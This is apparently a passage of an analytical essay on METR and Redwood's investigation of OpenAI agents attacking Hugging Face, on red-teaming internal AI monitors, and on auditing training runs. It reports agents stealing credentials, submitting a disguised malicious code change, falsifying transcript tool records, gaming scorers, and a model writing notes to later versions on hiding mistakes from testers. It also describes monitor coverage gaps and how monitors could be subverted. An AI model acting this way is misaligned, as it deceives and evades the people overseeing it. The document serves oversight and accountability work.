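The agreement guaranteed METR and Redwood the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, citing its intellectual property. The investigators therefore paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

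A paraphrase can convey what an agent decided, but it doesn't let readers judge the agent's tone or certainty. The investigators were sometimes unsure what a passage meant, and readers who have only the paraphrase can't correct a misreading. OpenAI had a legitimate interest to protect, since raw reasoning may help rivals copy a model, but that doesn't clearly justify a limit of 30 in particular.

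Where OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. A statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators mention it, they would have had to disclose that in the statement. This lets the investigators warn readers about a serious omission without revealing what was removed.

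The statement doesn't guarantee that everything important is in the report, though, because it doesn't cover the redactions mentioned in the text. One of these removed context on how the main model was trained and used. That omission may not matter much for the seven questions, but it could be very important for finding the root cause.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. OpenAI provided two rounds of edits and redactions between 19 and 24 August. A company under investigation can improve a report by pointing out factual errors that outsiders miss. Changes to emphasis and tone are more sensitive because they affect how alarmed readers will be.

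In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admit that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions.

This admission is unusually frank, and without it readers could only have guessed at the pressure. But the footnote doesn't identify the judgment calls, so readers can't tell whether they involved choosing a milder word here and there or leaving out an unflattering detail that didn't bear on any of the seven questions.

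### Was it independent?

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced the work as a "third-party assessment" that would inform its own report. By 26 August, OpenAI's summary of its findings described the work as an "independent investigation". METR and Redwood had also used "independent" in their title.

The commenter who refused to call the report truly independent objected to METR's reliance on OpenAI's goodwill, and also argued that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it. The commenter thought OpenAI was getting the publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny, and wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that US crash investigators have, by law if necessary.

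Other commenters were more concerned with the investigation's scope. One thought the team was far too small and asked why nobody outside the company was investigating the other times agents had compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. Another argued that the investigators should have insisted on seeing how the behaviour began and, if OpenAI refused, withdrawn and said so publicly. The investigators had some bargaining power because OpenAI had already announced their involvement.

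The investigators don't dispute most of the facts behind these complaints, since the critics found them in the investigators' own report. But they argue that the exercise sets "an excellent precedent". They point out that OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and made staff available at a very busy time, and they say it was very forthcoming when they asked for more.

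Withdrawing would probably have been a mistake, because the public would have been left with OpenAI's 37 pages and almost none of the agents' reasoning. The investigators also gained a lot from milder pressure. Each time they wrote in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI offered another visit, presumably in part because it didn't want to publish alongside a report that said so. This helped fill gaps in the data but didn't widen the seven questions, which a threat to withdraw might have done.

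The critics are right to object to the word "independent", however. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions and added one of its own, chose the first batches of evidence, and could cut text from the report. The answers to the seven questions still deserve considerable trust, because the investigators eventually saw nearly all the relevant transcripts and reported results that were bad for OpenAI. But the report provides no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem, and anyone who cites it as an independent review of the company's conduct claims more than the investigators do.

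Whether the investigation set a good precedent depends on how developers respond. The investigators worried that a harsh report would lead companies to refuse outside investigators, which is plausible while no company has to let them in. But a company that gets full credit for an investigation on narrow terms has little reason to offer wider ones. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic is somewhat encouraging, since it gives METR more time and lets it see more, but OpenAI hasn't yet shown what it would agree to a second time.

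## Evidence too large to read and partly falsified

By their last visit to OpenAI, Greenblatt and his two co-investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts, but they could read only a small part of them. Many were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so reading 1,300 transcripts that long would take more than 30 working years. The team had six days, so it spent much of its time finding out what the data contained, how much was missing and which parts it could believe.

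### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

The agents' message board was part of the package server's cache, where the server keeps copies of what it has downloaded. Agents posted a message by creating a folder there with the message as its name. OpenAI copied this part of the cache on 20 July. The copy held about 20 million files and folders, most of which weren't messages.

The agents began each message with "zz" to put it at the top of the cache listing, which their tool sorted by name in reverse alphabetical order. The investigators received only the 1.2 million entries that started this way, and worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the other 18.8 million. These didn't look like messages, but a random sample suggested that over 90% were traces of agents cheating on hacking tasks.

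Most of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files. A folder name can hold only a short text, so an agent sharing a program had to encode it as text and cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators' software looked for entries with matching beginnings and consecutive numbers, joined them in order and tried to decode the result. If a valid file came out, the grouping was almost certainly right. A search for entries that merely looked like file pieces would have included many ordinary messages.

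| Entries beginning with "zz" | Number | What they contained |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169 | 5,855 files, of which 4,489 could be decoded |
| Messages | 70,677 | Questions, answers, results, coordination and automated logs |
| Uncategorised | 81,751 | Probably pieces of files, for the most part |
| Total | 1,200,597 | |

Nearly all the messages date from 7 to 13 July. The investigators also give a lower count of about 63,000. That count seems to leave out the automated logs and the messages that coordinated work, since the other three categories add up to 63,363 for that week. The difference doesn't affect any of their conclusions.

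### Choosing the transcripts

OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as the vulnerabilities the agents had used or the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search finds only what the searcher already knows to look for, so it could easily miss an agent that spent days on the board working out how to fool the scorer and never touched Hugging Face.

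The investigators measured the gap by trying to trace messages on the board back to the transcripts. They drew 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and the transcripts showed who had written only three of those 15. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced six. Such a small sample settles very little, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere between 4% and 48%. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them, which was enough to show that most of the evidence was missing.

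The final set came from a search for any mention of the board, which returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can see exactly what such a search includes, and nobody has to decide in advance which agents were important.

The rule would still miss an agent that communicated only outside the main board. Some agents had set up another board on the same server about five hours earlier, and others exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on the package server. The investigators had a similar impression but didn't check it carefully.

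### Testing for missing transcripts

On the third visit, the investigators drew another 100 random messages, leaving out file pieces, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the exact action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 of them. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and for one it found nothing. (The rows of the table in Greenblatt's appendix add up to 101, so one of its counts must be slightly off.)

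In the sample, 93 of 100 messages were traceable, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 86.1% to 97.1% for the traceable share. The investigators' estimate that they had "a bit over 90%" of the activity on the board is therefore reasonable, but the sample alone can't exclude 87%. For 99 out of 100, the interval is 94.6% to 99.97%, so their claim that the agents in the dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages is probably true, though slightly stronger than this test can show.

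The computers the agents worked on sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased the agents' most recent actions from the transcripts. The investigators estimate that 3% to 4% of the activity was lost this way. They first estimated 7.5%, but OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for lowering the figure, so readers can't check the correction.

The messages without a matching action helped explain what was missing. Three were dated between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their senders' transcripts ended, which suggests that those transcripts had been cut short. Two came from one agent during a period that a reset had wiped. That agent remarked in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

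Because the test starts from messages on the board, it can't detect agents that only read the board, conversations held elsewhere or messages deleted before OpenAI made its copy. It also samples messages rather than agents, so it can easily miss agents that posted rarely. If 50 agents were missing from the transcripts and each had posted once, a random sample of 100 from more than 63,000 messages would include at least one of their messages less than 8% of the time, even if one of them had posted the stolen credentials. Finding a transcript also doesn't show that its contents are true.

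### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Without those times, the investigators could have described what the agents did but not how quickly the attack spread or who had an idea first.

They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a time-stamped web response. They assumed that the agent's steps between two such moments were evenly spaced. If step 100 took place at 14:00 and step 160 at 14:30, they would put step 120 at 14:10. A single command that ran for 20 minutes would therefore make the estimates around it inaccurate.

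To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The trials were mostly easy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually had others close by. The test therefore provided little evidence of the method's accuracy in long stretches without known times or at the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

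The team therefore asked OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions. At ten of them the agent had seen the time, and the method's estimates were correct to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were correct to within a few minutes. The check was valuable because the exact times came from OpenAI's systems rather than the transcripts, but the sample was small. If a quarter of the in-between estimates were badly wrong, a sample of ten would still include none of the bad ones about 6% of the time.

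The reconstructed times are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours, but not to show reliably which of two agents acted first when only minutes separated them. One agent seemed to have falsified its transcript before the message board existed. The investigators think this finding is wrong and suspect a bad time estimate, a transcript in the wrong order or a false detection.

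### Delegating the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol

The team used OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI let the team process 40 million tokens a minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The team ran twelve passes over the full set, each looking for one kind of behaviour. At the first limit, all twelve would have taken about 32 hours, which is most of a two-day visit.

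On each pass, the model read every transcript one stretch at a time, listed the entries that showed the behaviour and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read these and spot-checked the underlying passages. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators didn't have time to make much use of several of the passes.

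The investigators' agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. The figure of about 700 agents that joined the attack also comes from one of these searches, and while people can check ten cases by hand, nobody could check 700 very long transcripts.

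The results also depended on how strictly the model applied a definition. One pass found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. An investigator needs to know how to write the question given to the model, and to try several versions before trusting a percentage.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocuous description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents on the board had approved the change. Both analysis agents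 ran on the same model, so the second repeated the first's bias.

Greenblatt and his co-investigators worry that the accounts they received were too kind to the agents and exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. They also can't rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and its agents had knowingly helped others with forbidden work. Reading about that collaboration may have made it more inclined to cover for them. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have noticed any.

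The errors and the charitable readings are well documented, but the deception is only a possibility. The investigators think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They are less sure of their findings than they would be for an incident people could study by hand, but they couldn't have done this investigation in the time they had without AI agents. The practical question for the next investigation is how to check the agents' work.

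### Falsified records

The model writes the reasoning and commands in a transcript, and the developer's software adds tool records showing what each command returned. At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contain falsified tool records. This matters because an investigator would normally doubt what the model wrote but accept the tool records as fact.

The real number is probably higher, because the pass that found these 96 cases missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier pass for deception in general hadn't picked up the falsified records, and the investigators found them only when they followed up on its results. They then wrote a new question specifically about tampering.

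There are good reasons to think the falsification didn't distort the main findings. In the cases the investigators saw, agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they discussed their experiments openly on the board. A search for agents manipulating their own chains of thought found no evidence of it, so investigators can often tell from an agent's reasoning that a nearby record is false. The investigators also argue that if any agent had hidden something large, there would probably have been less successful attempts along the way, and they found none. This argument is plausible, but it relies on the same searches that missed some of the easy cases.

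Many agents also wanted to erase what was already in their transcripts. The investigators saw none succeed by 13 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the package server. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, so an agent could have changed or deleted messages before they were copied. The investigators think this is unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it.

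Henry (2026) objects in a blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, that the investigators had mostly the system's own description of itself and that nobody examined the model's internal computations. This is a little unfair, since most tool records are genuine and OpenAI had locked the main model away. Henry concedes that the methods for reading a model's internals are still immature, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that most of these methods struggle with long agentic tasks. For now, a better check on a suspicious transcript is a record from a computer that the agent didn't control. The investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the break-in, and an agent wouldn't have changed Hugging Face's logs by falsifying its own transcript.

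### Protecting the evidence

Six weeks after the report, METR drew the general lesson that reasoning, logs and other records help against a hostile agent only if the agent can't interfere with them (Rein 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*). Rein therefore wants developers to treat everything an agent produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted input, and to treat the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure. Rein acknowledges that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. Recent incidents were easier to notice because they left plenty of evidence in such records. In one case, OpenAI's monitor took no more than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

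In computer security, untrusted input is data that an attacker may have written, so a program must not believe or obey it without checking. For example, a transcript might contain a note to the model analysing it that a reviewer has already cleared the remaining steps. Treating the logging system as security-critical would mean guarding it as closely as a company's password servers and preventing the agents under observation from altering it.

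Rein's reassurance about current systems rests on incidents that people noticed, so it doesn't account for any that agents concealed well. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's pre-release tests of models also indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

The experience at OpenAI suggests some practical measures. A developer can send a copy of every log, as it is written, to storage that no agent can reach. It can also compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and give the hashes to the outside assessor at the start. The assessor can later confirm that the files are unchanged without having held any confidential data in the meantime. The hashes can reveal changes by the developer as well as by agents, but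 not whether a record was already false when the software wrote it. An investigator needs logs from more than one system to catch that.

Copying everything is expensive. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents handle new clients. They argue that logging every reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, and that the records are held by several companies that don't share them. A developer could start by copying the records of its riskiest work, such as hacking tests, and preserve everything else as soon as it suspects an incident. OpenAI did not copy the message board until a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Developers should also record the exact time of each action in the transcript itself, so that investigators don't have to estimate it later.

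A model that took part in an incident shouldn't be the only one to analyse it. A second model from a different developer would be less likely to share its tendencies, although models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes. A developer won't want to send raw transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an openly available model on its own machines. Investigators could also plant a few invented cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many each model finds.

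People still need to read some of the evidence themselves, including a random sample, because the passages a model recommends can't reveal what it missed. If an investigator reads 60 random stretches that the model marked as clean and finds nothing wrong, probably less than 5% of all the stretches marked clean are bad. Investigators also need enough context to understand each stretch. For most of the investigation, Greenblatt's team thought that "PHASEONE" on the message board meant a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The team also lost track of which agent had written one of the passages it reports, and couldn't check after leaving OpenAI's premises. An investigator who has to leave the data behind should therefore note which transcript each passage came from, and where in it, when first copying the passage.

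## Testing the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has admitted that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. While Greenblatt's team was reading transcripts, two more people from METR and Redwood were at OpenAI testing the monitoring system, which is supposed to pick up such signs. METR had run a similar test at Anthropic earlier in the year.

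Anthropic and OpenAI both use offline monitoring, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions after they happen and so can't prevent them. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, later filters can discard some of the monitor's flags before human reviewers see them. As far as GovAI knows, no other company has published anything about its offline monitoring.

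### What a monitor's user needs to know

Anyone who relies on a monitor has to know how much of the agents' activity it covers, how often it misses misbehaviour, how often it raises false alarms, and whether anyone acts on its alerts.

The researchers at OpenAI estimated that the system could monitor only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If harmful actions were equally common in all of that traffic, even a monitor that detected every harmful action in the traffic it covered would miss between 6% and 25% of them. The share could be higher if agents knew which traffic the monitor didn't cover. GovAI sensibly wants companies to report coverage separately for each type of deployment, because a company-wide average can hide a system with no monitoring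 at all.

More cases are missed at each later step. Suppose agents produce 1,000 harmful transcripts. The monitor receives 90% of them and flags 90% of those, the filters pass on 80% of the flagged transcripts, and reviewers recognise 75% of those as harmful. The company then finds 486 of the 1,000, although it could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it receives.

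GovAI also wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour and more than 8,600 in a day. If reviewers reach an alert a day late, the monitor will have done little to limit the damage, though it can still help them investigate it.

### Counting misses and false alarms

To measure misses, someone has to stage misbehaviour and count how often the monitor fails to flag it. If the monitor misses a fraction *p* of such cases, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, that is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

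A monitor that catches all of 60 staged attacks probably misses less than 5% of attacks like them. Lowering this 5% bound to 1% takes 300 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. One miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If a tester thinks of ten attacks and writes 30 versions of each, the monitor may well catch all the versions of an attack or none. The tester then has something closer to ten trials than 300, and the bound for ten is about 26%.

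The bound also holds only for the kinds of behaviour the tester tried. If the monitor catches 300 attempts to steal passwords, that is very little evidence that it would notice an agent quietly spoiling a safety experiment.

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would never miss anything. If agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alerts. At five minutes each, these would take 83 hours to review, a day's work for more than ten people.

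Suppose the agents also take ten harmful actions that day and the monitor catches nine. Then only about one alert in 112 is real, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred in a row may well dismiss the next one too. The developer can cut the alerts to 100 a day by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more harmful actions. The later filters also reduce the number of alerts reviewers must read, but they can discard real cases too.

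It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per action or per transcript. At 0.1% per action, a harmless transcript of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A developer that quoted the per-action rate but sent every flagged transcript to its reviewers would be sending them most of its long transcripts.

### Why the developer's own figures need a check

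A developer can measure a monitor's false alarms during ordinary work, since its reviewers see them every day. Nobody sees the cases the monitor misses, so any figure for them depends on how the developer looks for them.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of how much the monitor catches if employees notice only the obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 harmful transcripts and employees notice 20. A monitor that flags those 20 and 10 of the other 80 would score 100% on OpenAI's measure while catching 30% of the harmful transcripts.

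Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. It doesn't report how many of these the later filters pass on to a human reviewer. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring from what that company has published. It wants companies to report how many synthetic attacks reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer escalates. To measure escalation fairly, a developer would have to mix the attacks into the normal queue without telling the reviewers.

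These figures would be informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones, as GovAI acknowledges. If staff make an attack by adding a harmful ending to an ordinary transcript, the monitor may flag the sudden change of style rather than the harm. The developer could check this by adding harmless endings in the same way and counting how often the monitor flags them.

Even at a careful developer, the staff who devise the attacks may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the monitor about how an agent would misbehave. Another thousand attacks based on those assumptions would make 3/*n* smaller without testing anything that both groups had overlooked. *Red Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 4o4-ai's summary of a METR post, gives two reasons for METR's exercises: outsiders may find vulnerabilities that internal testing misses, and METR wants to learn how best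 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the OpenAI exercise focused mainly on how much agent activity the system monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. A single successful attempt shows that subversion is possible, but not that any current agent would try the same thing or manage it. An outsider who spends three weeks looking for weaknesses also doesn't produce a better estimate of how often the monitor fails, because a good tester drops unpromising ideas and builds on promising ones, so the attempts are neither random nor independent. After an exercise like this, outsiders still depend largely on the developer to learn the false-alarm rate and what reviewers do with alerts.

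It is also hard to know how many weaknesses remain after such a test. Two testers working separately could make a rough estimate from the overlap between their findings. If one found six weaknesses, the other found five, and three were the same, they would have found eight between them, and the usual estimate of the total would be 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. The true number would probably be higher, since both would tend to find the easy ones.

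### Two exercises of three weeks

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's public account | 26 March 2026 | 22 October 2026 |
| Testers | One from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Length | Three weeks | Three weeks (21 July to 11 August) |
| What they tested | Part of the internal agent monitoring and security systems | The internal misalignment monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July |
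| Private report | 26 pages | 61 pages |

Both exercises found weaknesses, and the companies say they have fixed some or all of them.

At OpenAI, the two researchers had access to the codebase, internal documentation, and the monitor's prompts and configuration. They interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. An assessor can learn much more this way than from a written description of a safeguard, because the code shows what the monitor receives and the people who run the monitor can say what happens when an alert arrives.

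It seems right to test a monitor of internal agents on the assumption that the agent knows how the monitor works. Developers increasingly use agents for internal work, including safety research and model training, and an agent that works on the company's code may be able to read some of the same files as the tester. For a product used by the public, there would be a strong objection that a tester who has read the monitor's instructions knows more than an agent would. That objection is weaker for internal agents, though the test may still make the monitor look worse than it would against today's agents.

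OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and a researcher who can read the source code could take a great deal. These rules protect the code better than a promise of confidentiality would, but they also stop the researchers from going back to their evidence later, a restriction that had already caused trouble for the Hugging Face investigators. Employees might also be less frank if an escort sat in on their interviews.

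The researchers tested OpenAI's system as it stood on one date, which was sensible because they couldn't have tested something that changed every day. But OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the exercise, and the researchers didn't evaluate those changes. The public account, which appeared ten weeks after the exercise ended, therefore described a system that OpenAI had since altered. The test at Anthropic covered only some of the company's systems. Anthropic's published sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes many of the systems that METR tested there.

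### What the assessors could publish

The full 61 pages went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations couldn't independently disclose those redactions, according to The Straits Times.

This arrangement is worse than the one for the Hugging Face report, under which readers had to be warned if OpenAI had cut something important without noting it in the text. METR similarly stated in its risk assessment of four companies that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader of the OpenAI summary can't tell whether the company cut a few technical terms or an entire finding.

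METR gave Anthropic the full report and shared a redacted version with some METR staff. According to 4o4-ai, METR was also exploring ways to use more of the detail in later risk reports. Even a redacted copy is useful because colleagues can question the tester's reasoning and use what the tester learned in three weeks in METR's other work.

According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which cites CNBC, METR and Redwood said the OpenAI pilot wasn't meant to provide full public transparency about the monitoring system, and that they expect more transparency in future evaluations. There are good reasons to keep the details private. A full account of how to get past a monitor would help anyone trying to do so, and future models might learn it from the public text.

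The same reasons don't apply to most of the figures GovAI asks for. An attacker would learn little about how to avoid the monitor from a miss rate or a detection time. Coverage is more sensitive because a detailed breakdown would show what isn't monitored, but a developer could give the breakdown to the assessor and publish only the total. METR and Redwood's coverage estimate for OpenAI is already public in roughly this form. An assessor could also publish how many weaknesses it found, how serious they were, and how many the developer had fixed when the assessor checked again.

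That last figure doesn't exist for OpenAI. The company told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this. OpenAI may well be right, and it had strong reasons to act quickly after July. But its staff could sincerely believe that a patch works because it stops the attempt described in the report, while a slightly different attempt would still succeed. To check a patch, the assessor should repeat the original attempt and then try many variations. If 60 independent variations all failed, the 3/*n* rule would give some assurance that the patch covers more than the original attempt.

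Such a check would take less time than the original exercise because the assessor would already know where to look, but it would need another agreement with the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists METR among the first assessors to work inside the company under new terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that it has preliminarily agreed with METR to another monitor assessment, which it intends to be broader. OpenAI and METR haven't settled the scope of that assessment, so METR could still ask for a retest of the July fixes.

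## What it takes to audit a training run

Testing a monitor shows whether a developer would notice an agent misbehaving, but an assessor usually has to look at the agent's training to find out why it misbehaves. Greenblatt's team couldn't do that at OpenAI, where training was out of scope, and METR wants future investigators to have access to training data for this reason.

OpenAI has disclosed that while it was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model repeatedly wrote instructions for its own later iterations on how to conceal mistakes and unusual behaviour from testers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. An auditor could investigate whether the training encouraged these notes and when the model began to write them.

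### Five questions and the records behind them

| Question | Records that help answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the scorers reward? | Task environments (the tasks with their files and simulated tools), scorer code, prompts of any scorer that is itself a model |
| Did the model misbehave, and did it score well when it did? | A sample of training transcripts with their scores |
| When did the misbehaviour appear? | Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), dated transcripts, change logs |
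| Could the scorers read the chain of thought? | Scorer code, logs of the text each scorer received |
| Did the developer follow its own stated rules? | The rules in force at the time, approvals, monitoring alerts, change logs |

A change log records who altered a task, a scorer or a setting, and when. Auditors need it because staff remove broken tasks, add new ones and repair scorers during a long run. An auditor who reads only the final scorer code will miss a fault that an engineer fixed halfway through, even though the model may have learned from it for weeks.

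Whether training rewarded a behaviour depends on how the alternatives scored. In common forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for that task. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts to repair a program. Four tamper with the tests and score 1.0, while the 12 honest ones average 0.2. The overall average is 0.4, so training pushes the model towards tampering, which scores 0.6 above it. If the honest attempts had also scored 1.0, training on these attempts would not have favoured tampering. An auditor therefore needs the scores of all the attempts at a task, including the honest ones.

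### Searching the training transcripts

An auditor looking for GPT-5.6 Sol's notes could use the kind of classifier METR has asked for and give it a question such as "Did the model write anything meant to help a later version of itself hide a mistake?" Before relying on the answers, the auditor should have people label a few hundred transcripts, including some with invented cases, and count the classifier's misses and false alarms. The auditor then draws a random sample from a complete index of the run, runs the classifier on it, and has people check the hits. Finally, the auditor compares the scores of the confirmed cases with those of other attempts at the same tasks.

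Suppose the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 transcripts. A random sample then needs about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. That sample would contain three cases on average, but it could easily contain one or five. Even if the auditor finds exactly three, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400.

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts will return about 300 false hits along with the three real ones. It will probably also miss some real cases. If it catches only 80% of them, the auditor needs about 37,500 transcripts for the same 95% chance of finding one.

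If the transcripts average 50,000 tokens, the 30,000 transcripts in the sample contain 1.5 billion tokens. A model could read them in under 40 minutes at the 40 million tokens a minute that OpenAI first allowed Greenblatt's team. A person would need about two and a half hours to read one transcript of that length, which is about 37,500 words, and about 19 working weeks to read all 303 hits in full. If the classifier marks the suspicious passage and a reviewer needs only ten minutes to judge it, reviewing all the hits would take about 50 hours.

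So reducing false alarms helps the auditor more than faster computers do. A second model could recheck the hits, and if it dismissed 90% of the false ones, reviewers would have 33 cases left, which would take them less than a day. But it might also dismiss real cases, especially if it reads transcripts as charitably as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

Rare behaviour can still matter because training runs are enormous. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, guesses that the reinforcement learning of one OpenAI model might have involved ten trillion tokens. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens, there would be 200 million transcripts, and a behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 would appear in 20,000 of them. A classifier could process the whole run in about 17 days at the highest speed Greenblatt's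 team had, but it would return two million false positives.

An auditor can also read fewer transcripts by sampling those where misbehaviour is more likely. If training directly strengthened a behaviour, that behaviour must have scored better than the alternatives, so successful attempts at tasks the model usually failed are a good place to look. If such attempts make up 5% of the transcripts and contain all the cases, the rate among them is one in 500, and reading 1,500 of them is enough. The auditor should still draw some transcripts at random, because this method misses misbehaviour that scored badly or occurred on easy tasks.

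### Comparing checkpoints

Training transcripts have dates, so an auditor can see that the notes became more common in, say, the third week of a run. But the tasks may have changed that week too. To tell a change in the model from a change in its tasks, the auditor has to give different checkpoints the same test.

The auditor writes a fixed set of situations in which the model could misbehave, runs checkpoints through each one many times, and looks for the point where the rate of misbehaviour rises. If the developer saved 100 checkpoints and the behaviour stays once it has appeared, the auditor can start in the middle and keep halving the range, which means testing about seven checkpoints instead of 100. The change log and the transcripts from just before the rise may show what the developer altered or what the model had begun to do without being penalised. If the rate climbs slowly over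 the whole run, no single change is likely to explain it.

Each test needs enough runs to distinguish a real change in behavior from chance. If a checkpoint misbehaves in two of 100 runs and a later one in six of 100, the difference could easily be chance. The same rates over 500 runs each, or 10 and 30 cases of misbehavior, would be hard to explain by chance.

Later checkpoints may also recognise the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results. In the version on OpenAI's site, they describe a model at the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities. In some scenarios, its reasoning about the test had become so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation or in training. A model like this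 could misbehave less in the auditor's tests than an earlier checkpoint because it is better at guessing what the test is, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that its behaviour had improved. The auditor should therefore read the chains of thought as well as count the outcomes, and compare the results with what the model did in ordinary training tasks.

### Retraining without the suspect tasks

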